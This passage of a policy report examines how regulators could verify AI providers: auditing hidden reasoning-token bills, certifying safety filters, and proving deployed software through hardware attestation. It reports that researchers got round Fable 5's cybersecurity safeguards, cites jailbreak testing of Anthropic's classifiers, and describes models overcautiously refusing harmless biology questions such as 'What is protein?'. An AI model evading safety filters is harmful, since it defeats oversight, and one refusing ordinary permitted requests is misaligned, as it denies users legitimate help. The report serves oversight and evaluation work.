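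The imbalance between hidden and visible tokens is often greater. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that four OpenAI models used between 25 and 46 hidden reasoning tokens per answer token. At 25 to one, the customer sees about 4% of the output. Prices for hidden tokens in 2025 ranged from $15 per million for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to $600 per million for OpenAI's o1-pro.

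Providers have cause to hide a model's reasoning. It is long and full of false starts, and competitors could use it to copy the model. Some providers offer a summary, but nobody can count the original tokens from it. Anthropic returned the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4 in encrypted form, so customers had a copy they could not read.

A customer can check the count for visible text by splitting it into tokens with the same software the model uses and comparing the totals. The count can still be disputed, because the same text can sometimes be split in more than one way. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) proposes that a trusted auditor send the provider requests one after another and apply a statistical test to the reported counts. The test is designed to detect misreporting eventually while rarely flagging an honest provider.

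### CoIn: sampling the hidden text

*CoIn* ("Counting the Invisible"; Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check hidden tokens without reading all of them. The method needs an auditor whom both sides trust.

1. The provider divides the reasoning into blocks of, say, 256 tokens. It turns each token and each block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, using a model that the auditor has chosen.
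2. The provider computes a fingerprint for each token from these embeddings. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. This is a hash tree, and the auditor receives the last fingerprint. The provider can't change any token afterwards without changing that fingerprint too.
3. If a customer questions the bill, the auditor asks for the embeddings of some randomly chosen tokens, along with the neighbouring fingerprints in the tree. From these it recomputes the last fingerprint and checks that it matches.
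4. Two small neural networks score how well the sampled tokens fit their block, and how well the block relates to the answer.
5. If the scores are high enough, the bill passes. Otherwise the auditor tries another block. If no blocks are left, it flags the provider, and the customer can ask to see the original reasoning.

The ship problem would give 11 blocks. By default, an audit would start with three or four of them and sample about 26 tokens in each. The tree would have 4,096 places, the next power of two above 2,624, so the auditor would need 12 neighbouring fingerprints to check each token.

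The fourth step is needed because the tree only commits the provider to a set of tokens, some of which could be filler unrelated to the question.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a model whose reasoning is public. They took 1,000 examples from each of five collections, covering medicine, coding, general reasoning and two kinds of maths, and added false tokens to them. CoIn's detection rate was highest, averaging 94.7%, when false tokens outnumbered genuine ones by three to one, which would mean the provider was charging for four times the real amount. When only 10% of the tokens were false, CoIn detected 40.1% of cases.

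Sun and colleagues reply that a provider has less to gain from a small inflation. That is true of a single bill, but 10% of a large provider's sales would be a lot of money. A customer could also audit several bills. If the audits were independent, auditing five bills that each had 10% false tokens would catch at least one about 92% of the time, though five audits would also give an honest provider five chances to be wrongly flagged.

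Honest providers would sometimes fail these tests, because real reasoning includes dead ends that have little to do with the final answer. The test that compares blocks with answers passed 87.9% of honest samples, and the test that compares tokens with blocks passed 82.9%. A full audit should produce fewer false accusations than these figures imply, because the auditor keeps trying other blocks. Raising the pass mark catches more inflated bills but also flags more honest ones.

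After a false accusation, the provider may have to reveal reasoning it wanted to keep secret. Even a successful audit reveals some of it. With blocks of 256 tokens, an honest provider disclosed the embeddings of 38% of its blocks on average, and just under 4% of its tokens. When Sun and colleagues had a language model try to reconstruct the text from this material, it recovered the general meaning but not the wording. A provider worried about competitors might still object to disclosing that much, and CoIn can't work without its cooperation.

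### Predicting how long the reasoning should have been

PALACE, a method from Wang and colleagues, estimates how much reasoning a similar question should have needed, without examining the disputed request's hidden text.

The provider first releases sample prompts with its model's full reasoning and answers. The auditor uses them to train a small language model to predict the length of the reasoning from the prompt and the answer. The auditor then trains separate versions of this model further for subjects such as maths, coding and medicine. This further training scores each prediction as one minus its relative error, so a prediction of 2,600 tokens when the true count is 2,000 scores 0.7.

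To check a bill, the auditor uses a sorting program that identifies the subject and selects the matching version. The auditor then compares that version's prediction with the reported count and flags the bill if they differ too much. Many flagged bills, or a large gap between the predicted and reported totals, would suggest that the reported counts are inflated.

The training and test data came from DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained on its output. Wang and colleagues tried four auditing models with 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 33% of the true length. For the ship problem, that range is about 1,760 to 3,490 tokens. The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most accurate of the four in every subject except coding.

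| Subject | Predictions within 33% | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 88.4% | 18.4% | 4.8% |
| Maths | 63.8% | 36.5% | 6.7% |
| Medicine | 59.7% | 33.6% | 16.7% |
| Coding | 58.4% | 48.5% | 7.8% |

These estimates are much better than guesses based only on prompt and answer length, but they are poor evidence about any single bill. An auditor who flagged every maths bill outside the 33% range would wrongly flag roughly 360 of every 1,000 honest ones. Totals are more useful because high and low estimates partly cancel out, although a steady 5% overcharge would still be hard to detect. Accuracy also depends heavily on the auditing model. The weakest of the four was within 33% on only 34% of coding problems, and its total for medicine was wrong by 56%.

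Both methods rely on evidence from the provider. *Token Inflation* (2026) found that a provider can fabricate such evidence and concluded that stronger guarantees need independent proof of the computation, for example from trusted execution, in which a chip isolates the program.

### Whether real providers have misreported

There have been plenty of billing errors and disputes, but the cases below don't show a major provider deliberately reporting false token counts.

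The largest set of complaints comes from Vaudit, a start-up that audits AI bills. It reviewed $34 million of invoices from 60 companies between March and June 2026 and identified about $1.7 million, or 5%, as overcharges, according to Outlook Business. Most of the problems involved Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. The reported cause was AI agents repeatedly retrying tasks they had failed. In that case, the model may actually have used the billed tokens, and the dispute is about who should pay for wasted work.

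Anthropic and OpenAI denied that there were billing errors. Providers refunded about 80% of the contested fees, but they may have done so because a refund costs less than a dispute with a large customer. Vaudit also has a commercial interest in finding errors and acknowledged that it couldn't independently verify the invoices.

Providers have acknowledged some billing errors. In the forum thread *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), Google staff confirmed that a bug had overcharged customers for using Google search through its AI service from 7 to 14 April 2026, and that customers' spending caps had failed to stop the overcharges. OpenAI reported on its status page that it had deducted some charges twice on 1 July, and corrected the balances. Anthropic blamed a fault in its billing system for a $16.62 million bill to a South Korean developer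 and said that it never took the money, according to IT之家's *后续：Anthropic 回应 1662 万美元 AI 天价账单，计费系统 Bug 导致* (2026).

Smaller sellers may deserve more suspicion. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) describes an audit of 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models. Seven showed signs consistent with artificially lengthened answers, though the researchers stress that this is not proof of misconduct. A certified token counter would not protect customers from this practice, because it would correctly count the unnecessary words.

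One billing error may instead have undercharged customers. In the forum thread *URGENT* (2026), customers complained that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had become more expensive in March 2026, and Google staff traced the increase to a billing bug they had recently fixed. If the fix raised bills, Google had probably been charging too little before, and customers had little reason to complain about that.

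### Counting too much and counting too little

That difference matters because customers need a meter that catches charges for tokens the model never produced, while a regulator that taxed or limited computing would need one that catches computing the provider left out of its report.

A regulator might want such a count because a provider can make up for less training by using more computing on each answer. Ansari gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ training operations if a model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ if it can make many attempts or reason for longer. A rule based only on the amount of training would miss the model with less training.

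Charging by the token gives some protection against understated counts. A provider that lowered the counts on its bills would lose revenue, so it would have to bill customers for the full count and report a lower one to the regulator. Quebec's restaurants did much the same when they gave every customer a receipt and then deleted some of the sales from the register. A regulator could collect bills from customers and check whether they appear in the provider's report. But this works only where someone pays by the token. Free users, flat-fee subscribers and the provider's own researchers don't get a bill for each request.

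The technical checks transfer unevenly:

| Check | If the count is too high | If the count is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Recounting visible text | Works for the prompt and answer | Works if the regulator can get the text |
| CoIn | Catches heavy inflation, often misses 10% | Does not transfer |
| Predictive auditing | Rough for one bill, better for totals | Transfers, but only for requests the regulator knows about |
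| Signed receipts | Can reveal a charge that appears twice | Can reveal a missing request if someone else has a record of it |

CoIn doesn't transfer to under-reporting because it looks for tokens that shouldn't be there. If a provider left out part of the reasoning, the rest would still be genuine and relevant to the answer, so CoIn would have nothing to flag. Similarly, a cash register's hash chain can't reveal a sale that a waiter never entered.

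Predictive auditing transfers better, since a reported count can be suspiciously far below the prediction as well as above it. But the regulator would need reliable training examples, because a provider that wanted its counts to look normal would now benefit from examples with unusually short reasoning.

Signed receipts come closest to addressing omitted requests. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that buy model calls through a broker. When one party hands a call to another, both sign a record of it, which they can submit separately from the bill. A call that appears in the records but not on the bill is evidence of an omission. The system added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, which few people would notice. A regulator could use the same records, but they wouldn't help if both parties wanted to hide the call, or if the provider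 ran the model for itself, because there would be no second party to sign.

Even a perfect token count would not measure computing work, because a large model typically does far more work per token than a small one. *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026) notes that China's official count of daily token calls rose from about 100 billion in early 2024 to over 140 trillion by March 2026, but argues that raw counts can't measure computing work across different models. It proposes a standard unit that accounts for the work of both reading the prompt and producing the answer. Each meter would have a stated margin of error.

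### What could play the part of purchase records

A tax inspector who doubts a café's reported sales can check them against how much food it bought. The nearest equivalents for an AI provider are its chips, electricity and revenue, but these are evidence about its total computing, not about individual requests.

A provider's chip purchases show the most computing it could have done. Suppose its chips could do 100 units of work in a month and it reports 60. The other 40 might be unreported requests, or the chips might have been idle or training a new model. Electricity use would help rule out idle chips, since busy chips use more power, but it would not distinguish training from answering customers.

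These records are most useful if they come from chip makers and power companies, because a provider that supplies its own can adjust them to match its token report. Ethiopian firms did something similar when they reported higher costs once machines recorded their sales.

Revenue is easier to audit but hard to convert into tokens. At OpenAI's 2025 prices, $600,000 could have bought 15 billion output tokens from o3 or 1 billion from o1-pro. A regulator could not closely estimate the count from revenue without knowing which models customers had used and what discounts they had received.

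Batching also limits how precisely anyone can divide computing among requests. Providers process many customers' requests together because it is cheaper, so the cost of one request depends on which others share the chips. *Token-as-a-Utility* presents a mathematical result that rules out metering each request separately under these conditions, and proposes selling capacity and consumption as separate products. Chip and power records are therefore better for checking a provider's monthly total than for finding a particular missing request. The regulator would still need to establish how large a gap is normal for an honest provider before treating a gap as evidence of under-reporting.

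## Safety filters: what a mandate could certify

A certifier can reject a sales recorder that gets a single sale wrong, because the record only has to match what happened. Safety filtering involves judgement, so the certifier has to accept some mistakes and decide how many.

### Setting an error rate

A filter can block a harmless request or let a harmful one through. Making it stricter reduces the second kind of error but increases the first.

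Suppose a provider receives ten million harmless requests and 1,000 harmful ones a day. If its filter blocks 0.5% of the harmless requests and 95% of the harmful ones, it makes 50,000 wrongful blocks and 950 correct ones, so more than 98% of its blocks are mistakes. Cutting the wrongful rate to 0.05% leaves 5,000 wrongful blocks, or 84% of all blocks. Because harmful requests are rare, even a filter with low error rates can be wrong most of the times it blocks something.

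To measure these rates, a certifier needs a test set of requests that experts have labelled harmful or harmless. The set must be large if errors are rare. Even if a filter made no mistakes on the harmless requests, the set would need about 6,000 of them to give 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 0.05%.

The result also depends on what is in the set. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Anthropic models refused to screen harmless biological sequences: Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. These refusals came from the models themselves, not from a separate filter, but they show how high an error rate can be on a difficult subject. Scoring a refusal as a detected hazard, instead of leaving it out, changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude.

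Test sets also go out of date. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives accuracy scores for a filter still offered in June 2026, but the tests date from September 2024. The scores run from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. Each score summarises the filter's performance across all levels of strictness, so a regulator could not calculate from it how many harmless messages the filter would block at any one level.

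The correct answers in a filter's test set also change sometimes. Anthropic's published list of what its cybersecurity filter should block includes finding software flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. When a competitor releases a better model, the correct answer for some requests changes from "block" to "allow".

### Four vendors, four kinds of filter

The four main vendors have made quite different design choices, as Ansari found.

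| Vendor | Where the filter sits | Who controls it | What the vendor publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A paid layer around the model | The customer | Categories, settings and a headline success rate |
| Anthropic (Fable models) | Anthropic's servers, on every request | Anthropic | Blocked subjects, a detailed cybersecurity list and research papers |
| Google | Inside the model service | Google for a few core harms, the customer for the rest | Categories and settings |
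| OpenAI (moderation tool) | A separate free tool that developers call | The developer | Categories and the 2024 accuracy scores |

Amazon's filter sorts prompts and answers into six categories, according to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Customers set each category to none, low, medium or high, and can choose to detect harmful content without blocking it (AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*). AWS advertises that the product blocks "up to 88%" of harmful content. A certifier could make little use of that figure without knowing the setting that produced it and the share of harmless content blocked at that setting.

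Enterprise AI World's *AWS Introduces New Policy Guardrails for Safeguarding GenAI* reports that a company can also make an Amazon filter compulsory for every model call its staff make. This is the nearest private equivalent of a mandate. It works because Amazon, as a third party, enforces the company's rule on its developers. If a regulator imposed a filter on Amazon, Amazon would have to apply the rule to itself, with no such third party to enforce it.

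Google always blocks child sexual abuse material and personally identifiable information, and lets customers set the thresholds for other harms (Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*). According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default because Google considers the model safe enough for most uses without them. A certificate for these filters would also have to fix their settings, since customers could otherwise leave them off.

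OpenAI's tool is only advisory. The model answers as usual, the tool scores the request and the answer, and the developer decides what to do with the scores. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block. It also plans to keep upgrading the tool, so developers who rely on particular scores may have to recalibrate. A regulator could certify the tool and still know very little about what users see, since a developer can ignore the scores.

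Anthropic gives customers the least control. On its Fable models, the filter checks every request and everything else the model reads, so a file or a search result can trigger a block. A less capable model then usually answers. Customers can turn off this switching but not the filter itself, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. In some categories, including biology, Anthropic charges for a request even if the filter blocks it before the model writes anything. The charge is meant to deter coordinated attacks, but customers also pay it when the filter blocks a harmless question.

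Users do not always know that a filter has acted. Anthropic at first hid its safeguards against using Fable 5 to develop other advanced models. After criticism it made them visible and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A rule requiring providers to tell users when a filter blocks a request would be easy to write, and users could then report mistakes that a test set had missed.

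### What filters cost and what they stop

The best published figures come from two papers by Anthropic researchers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for information about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer system that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 1% overhead in the table comes from Anthropic's announcement of the newer system.

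| Measure | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% of traffic flagged |
| Harmful requests stopped | Over 95% of test attempts, against 14% without the filters | In over 1,700 hours of testing, no single method got full answers to all eight test questions |

The drop in the filters' extra computing cost from 23.7% to 1% removes a serious objection to a mandate. Cunningham and colleagues also report a 40-fold saving, but they measured it against an intermediate design that cost about 50% more than the 2025 filters.

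The refusal figures are harder to compare because the first is a rise in refusals, while the second, 0.05%, is the share of real traffic the new system would have flagged in a trial run. Some of the flagged requests were presumably harmful, so 0.05% is probably an upper limit on the share wrongly blocked. On ten million requests a day, that would be at most 5,000 wrongful blocks. Both systems cover a narrow set of subjects, and a filter that covered more would block more requests.

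The measures of success also differ. One is a percentage of automated test attempts, and the other is the outcome of a contest among human testers. Both are useful, but a regulator could not tell from them how much better the second system is at stopping harmful requests. A mandate would have to specify common measures before regulators could compare firms.

A mandate would also have to specify whether to count affected sessions or blocked requests. According to Anthropic, Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average at launch. If a typical session had 20 requests and each affected session had one block, 5% of sessions would be 0.25% of requests, and a firm could truthfully report either number.

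### Two months of one model's filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it had deliberately made too strict. They blocked almost all questions about biology. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in launch week the system switched to a weaker model when asked "What is protein?" Within days the same question got a normal answer.

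On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning of a report that researchers had got round Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It then trained a new filter, and the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new versions. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The new filter stops the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old one.

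In August Anthropic changed the biology filter in the opposite direction. It rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained it, which cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests (Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026)). Anthropic checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement gives no figure for the ones it missed. The update reached Anthropic's own services before those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so for a time the same model had different filters on different services.

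A certificate for the filters issued on launch day would have been out of date in three weeks. The Batch's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* points out that independent testers of the model face the same problem, because a score taken with the filters on describes "a moving target". A certified filter would keep changing, unlike Germany's certified signing modules, which stay fixed while the software around them changes.

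The June episode was also the closest a government has come to approving a filter, but there was no agreed standard for approval. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found the safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which is encouraging but is not the same as passing a defined test. Anthropic itself says that governments have no agreed basis for deciding when a way around a filter is serious enough to act on, and it is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies.

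### Green Dam

China tried to require a single filter on every new computer. In May 2009 its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology ordered manufacturers to supply a program called Green Dam Youth Escort with all PCs sold in mainland China from 1 July, either installed or on a disc. The official aim was to protect children from pornography. The ministry said in its notice comprehensive testing and pilot use had shown the program to be effective.

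Wolchok, Yao and Halderman tested Green Dam for less than 12 hours and found two serious security flaws (*Analysis of the Green Dam Censorware System*, 2009). One allowed any website a user visited to take control of the computer. The other could have let the software's maker, or someone impersonating it, install malicious code through an update. The maker quickly fixed the first flaw but left the version number at 3.17, and the researchers found another flaw in just over an hour. A certificate for version 3.17 would therefore have covered two different programs, both unsafe.

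Besides pornography, the program blocked political terms, such as references to the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. When a user typed a blocked phrase, the program shut down the application they were using. It reportedly detected nudity by looking for large areas of skin colour. The newspaper Southern Weekly reported that it blocked publicity pictures for a film about the cartoon cat Garfield but failed to recognise nudity in people with darker skin.

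The ministry postponed the order on 30 June, the day before it was due to take effect. In August it dropped the requirement for home and business computers but kept it for schools, internet cafés and other public machines. *An Analysis of the Green Dam Youth Escort Software* links the retreat to intense international media attention. Foreign governments and business groups had also objected. By July 2010, with no more state funding, one of the two development teams had disbanded and the other was struggling to survive.

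Green Dam shows what can go wrong when everyone has to use one product. A single programming error would have exposed a whole country's new computers, and the government's testing had missed flaws that three outsiders found in a day. Those flaws were unrelated to how well the program recognised pornography, so no test set of pictures and phrases would have revealed them. A certifier would need to examine a filter's security separately from its accuracy.

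Green Dam is weaker evidence against a common filter for AI services. The software was badly written, and its makers had only weeks to repair it before the deadline. It also ran on people's own computers, so every user would have had to install a fix. An AI provider can replace the filter on its servers for everyone at once. Because the ministry withdrew the main requirement before it took effect, nobody learned whether a compulsory filter would have protected many children.

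### One certified filter

A regulator could certify one filter and require every provider to install it. This is technically possible, since Amazon's product already works with models hosted elsewhere. Inspectors would also know exactly which software to look for.

Updating a shared filter would be a constant problem. Whenever someone found a weakness, the certifier would have to approve a repair within days or leave every provider exposed while it tested one. The filter's mistakes would also affect every provider. When Fable 5 balked at "What is protein?", a student could ask another company's model, but that wouldn't help if all the models used the same filter.

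The danger to free expression is greatest here too, because whoever writes the filter's rules decides what every AI service in the country may answer, and could block a political subject with one update. Green Dam's makers scrambled their blocklists, so the public learned what was on them only when researchers decoded the files. Publishing the rules and requiring a public decision for each new subject would help, but would make updates slower still.

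### A performance standard

Under a performance standard, each provider would build its own filter and meet published limits, such as blocking at least 95% of harmful test requests and no more than 0.1% of harmless ones. Both limits are necessary because a filter could meet the first by blocking everything, and a firm penalized only for letting harmful requests through would move in that direction.

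A limit on the average rate of wrongful blocks isn't enough to protect expression. Suppose 10,000 of the ten million harmless requests come from biologists, and all 5,000 wrongful blocks fall on them. The provider's overall rate is only 0.05%, but half of the biologists' requests are blocked. The standard would need separate limits for subjects where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

The automated part of this testing could keep up with frequent updates, because a computer could run several thousand test requests after each change. Expert testing is much slower. Ten people working full-time would need more than four weeks to complete 1,700 hours, which is longer than the time between Fable 5's launch and its new cybersecurity filter. A sensible rule would require the automated test for every update and the expert test at fixed intervals or after a major change.

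Separate filters are less likely to share a flaw, unless every firm trains its filter on the same public test. So the regulator would have to keep some test requests secret and replace them regularly. It should also send them while posing as an ordinary user, so that a firm could not tighten its filter for the test. The government would still influence what people can ask by choosing the harmful examples, but if it published the categories, voters and courts could at least see what it counted as harmful. Anthropic's cybersecurity list, which ranges from ransomware to routine debugging, is detailed enough to serve as a starting point.

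### Certifying the firm's process

The regulator could instead certify how a firm develops and changes its filter. Auditors would check that the firm writes down its rules, consults experts, tests each new version and deals with complaints. Ansari notes that Anthropic already holds a similar certificate for ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems.

This approach suits frequent updates best because the certificate stays valid after each one. It also lets each firm keep its own filter, which limits shared flaws, and gives the government little say over which subjects to block. But firms would keep that power, and all of them might block a subject that is lawful but unpopular.

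The main weakness of certifying the process is that a careful process can still produce a poor filter. Anthropic's August update would probably satisfy a process auditor, because the company revised its rules, took advice and tested the result. But a regulator would still not know how many harmful requests the new version let through.

A performance standard limited to a few severe harms, with process audits for updates made between expert tests, therefore looks more workable than a single compulsory filter. Google always blocks certain core harms and lets customers choose other settings. A regulator could use a similar division to keep the compulsory part small.

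### Models that users can change

Ansari reports that retraining a model can remove its internal safeguards, while controls outside the model, on the provider's platform, can survive. A separate filter can therefore keep working if a customer retrains a model but still runs it on the provider's servers. However, a certificate that relied on the model's own refusals would no longer be valid for the retrained version.

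Like a logging duty, any filter mandate can do little about models that people run privately. The developer could supply a certified filter with the download, but the user could leave it out, much as Chinese users could uninstall Green Dam. A performance test would measure the model as released, and a process audit could check what the developer did before releasing it. To prevent a severe harm that a downloadable model could cause, the regulator would have to act before the release.

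## Sealed hardware: proving which software an AI service ran

Certifying a filter or a logger achieves little if the provider can run a different version afterwards. An inspector can look at the seal on a cash register, but an engineer can replace the software on an AI provider's servers in minutes. Some chips can now give an outsider evidence of what software they are running. They do this with a trusted execution environment, an area of the chip that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it.

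### How attestation works

The evidence is a signed statement called a remote attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a typical sequence:

1. When the isolated area starts up, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into it. This fingerprint is the measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys, keeps the secret one and hands the public one to the chip.
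3. The chip signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key. It signs with a key that its maker built in and that nobody should be able to extract.
4. An outsider checks the signature against the maker's published key, then compares the measurement with the fingerprint of the certified version.
5. If both checks succeed, the outsider encrypts a request with the program's public key, so that only that program can read it.

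Suppose a regulator has certified a service with a safety filter, and the software's fingerprint is 8d. If the provider removes the filter, the fingerprint changes to, say, 5b, and no longer matches the certified one. As long as the hardware's protection holds, the provider can't get the chip to sign 8d for the altered software. A fingerprint would also have exposed the repair that Green Dam's maker made without changing the version number.

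The fingerprint doesn't reveal what the software does, so somebody has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. If the code is public, anyone can do this. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how auditors compare attestations with the fingerprints of published code, and how public logs keep both so that people can later check what ran on a given day. A provider that wants to keep its code secret would have to show it to the certifier, who could publish the fingerprint without the code.

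Frequent updates are a bigger problem because any change to the measured software produces a new fingerprint. A regulator would have to approve new fingerprints as fast as providers update their filters, or keep the certified part small and stable, as Germany does.

### Tying a log, a meter or a filter to a model

A model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, are usually too large to include in the software that starts first. The sealed program can instead compute the model's fingerprint when it loads the weights, and stop if it is not on the approved list. If the monitoring module is part of the same program, one attestation can cover both the module and the model.

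For each request, this program would decrypt the text, run the filter, pass the request to the model, count the tokens, sign a record and encrypt the answer. The count would include the hidden reasoning tokens, which outside auditors can only sample or estimate. The filter could inspect text that neither the provider nor the regulator stores, which would ease part of the privacy problem.

*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) proposes a format for the signed records. Each record has a fixed number of fields, usually eight to twelve, each holding the fingerprint of one aspect of an event, such as the input, the output, the model version or the previous record. One field can hold the measurement of the software that handled the event. Because all records are the same length, they reveal less than ordinary logs, where a long entry might show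 that a patient's file included a scan.

In tests with made-up events, creating and signing one of these records took 28.4 microseconds, so a single thread could handle about 35,000 a second. That time does not include waiting for permanent storage, which was the main limit on Beshane's receipt prototype. Kao's security proofs cover forged and altered records, but not events that never reach the recorder. Kao's company, Codebat Technologies, has applied for patents on some implementation details, so a regulator would need to settle licensing before making the format compulsory.

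The isolated areas that Schnabl and colleagues used have no permanent storage, so a log would have to be kept on disks that the operator controls. The operator could then lose records or restore an older copy of the log, and every remaining record would still have a valid signature.

Sending fingerprints of the log to an outside party limits this. In Beshane's tests, grouping 100,000 records under one signed fingerprint took 97 milliseconds, and checking that a record was in the group took about 4 microseconds. A provider could therefore send the regulator a fingerprint every few minutes using almost no computing time.

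When combined with attestation, a receipt also shows that the approved software made the decision, provided the key that signs the receipts exists only inside a sealed program with a known measurement.

### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

Attestation can show that a provider is running exactly the filter a laboratory tested. If that filter misses a tenth of harmful requests, the sealed version will miss them too, so a regulator would still have to test the filter.

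Attestation also can't show that all the traffic went through the certified software. If a provider has 1,000 sealed servers and 100 ordinary ones, every attestation from the sealed servers can be genuine, and the log can be complete for the requests they handled, but it will omit everything that went to the other 100. This is the same kind of under-recording as when a restaurant doesn't enter a lunch in its cash register.

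Customers can catch some of this because their software can refuse to send a request until it has checked an attestation. This check would be automatic, whereas Quebec's diners had to ask for a bill. Regulators could run the same check through ordinary accounts. Neither check covers use by the provider's own researchers or by a customer who prefers to stay out of the log.

To find the missing servers, a regulator needs to know how many chips the provider has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI through its hardware, including a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. If a provider had 10,000 registered chips and only 9,000 produced attestations, it would have to account for the other 1,000, which might be training a new model or waiting for repair. Ansari considers such a registry achievable in the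 near term, partly because few factories make advanced chips.

Many people reach a model through an app or a reseller, so the path from the customer to the sealed program matters too. Miller describes gateways that pass encrypted prompts on to the protected machine. If a gateway has to read the prompts, for example to choose between models, it becomes another place where a request can be misdirected, and the protected machine's attestation doesn't cover what happens there.

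### A prototype that links an audit to each answer

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working prototype for running safety tests. An auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the provider can't prepare the model for them, and the provider wants to keep the model's weights secret. Both send encrypted files to a sealed program that neither controls. The program runs the test and publishes the result with an attestation containing the fingerprints of the model and the audit.

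When customers later use the model, another sealed program checks that the model's fingerprint matches the one in the audit. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and the audit result. A customer who gets a dangerous answer from a model with a good score could take the statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit was inadequate.

The researchers tested the system on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an openly available model. They had to compress the model to four bits per parameter to fit it into memory. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks and compared the results with those of the uncompressed model on a GPU, the type of chip that normally runs AI models.

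| Benchmark | Task | Compressed model, sealed | Full model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarise a document in 150 characters | Similarity of 0.47 to a reference summary | 0.58 |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice questions | 51.4% correct | 58.9% correct |
| ToxicChat | Reply to users' messages, including attempts to provoke harmful answers | 2.4% toxic replies | 2.6% toxic replies |

The lower scores come mainly from the compression and a shorter limit on the text the model could take in. The seal does not seem to have caused them, since the same compressed model got 52.6% and 48.6% of the MMLU questions right when it ran unsealed on ordinary processors. The effect of compression is a problem for certification because the design lets a provider have a compressed copy audited and then offer customers the full model, on the basis that the two are roughly equivalent. A difference of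 more than seven percentage points on MMLU suggests that a regulator shouldn't assume this.

The costs need some care, because the paper's headline figure does not include the seal:

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, four processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Unsealed, four cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Unsealed, eight cores, same hourly price as the sealed machine | 3.54 | $3.01 |
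| GPU | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues report that their approach costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but that figure compares an unsealed four-core processor ($2.61) with the GPU ($0.12). The sealed version costs about 48 times as much as the GPU and about twice as much as an unsealed processor. Most of the difference between sealed and unsealed is rent for a larger machine, because the host computer uses some of the capacity. With the same number of cores, sealing slowed the model by only 10%.

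So the big slowdown comes from the lack of a GPU. Nitro Enclaves work only with ordinary processors, and at 1.84 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens take 15 hours instead of eight minutes. The researchers expect a version on GPUs with built-in isolation to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference, but they didn't build one.

Even the processor version is affordable for an occasional audit. A test of 6,000 harmless requests, enough to check for a very low rate of wrongful blocks, would cost about $89 at 256 tokens per answer. It would take nearly ten days on one machine, or about one day on ten. The multiple of 48 would be prohibitive only if it applied to every customer's request.

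The design also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which makes the sealed hardware. Amazon sells access to AI models too, so under a mandate it could be vouching for itself. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit separately on several makers' hardware and letting each party choose which attestation to believe. But the secret test questions and weights would then be in several places, and one broken system would be enough to expose them.

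### How ready the hardware is

Ansari's April study rates commercial remote attestation "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research. A version that could withstand a determined government with access to the hardware still "requires R&D". Ansari gives the same lower rating to using trusted execution environments to prove what an AI chip has been computing. The Cambridge prototype doesn't contradict that rating, because it ran a small model on ordinary processors.

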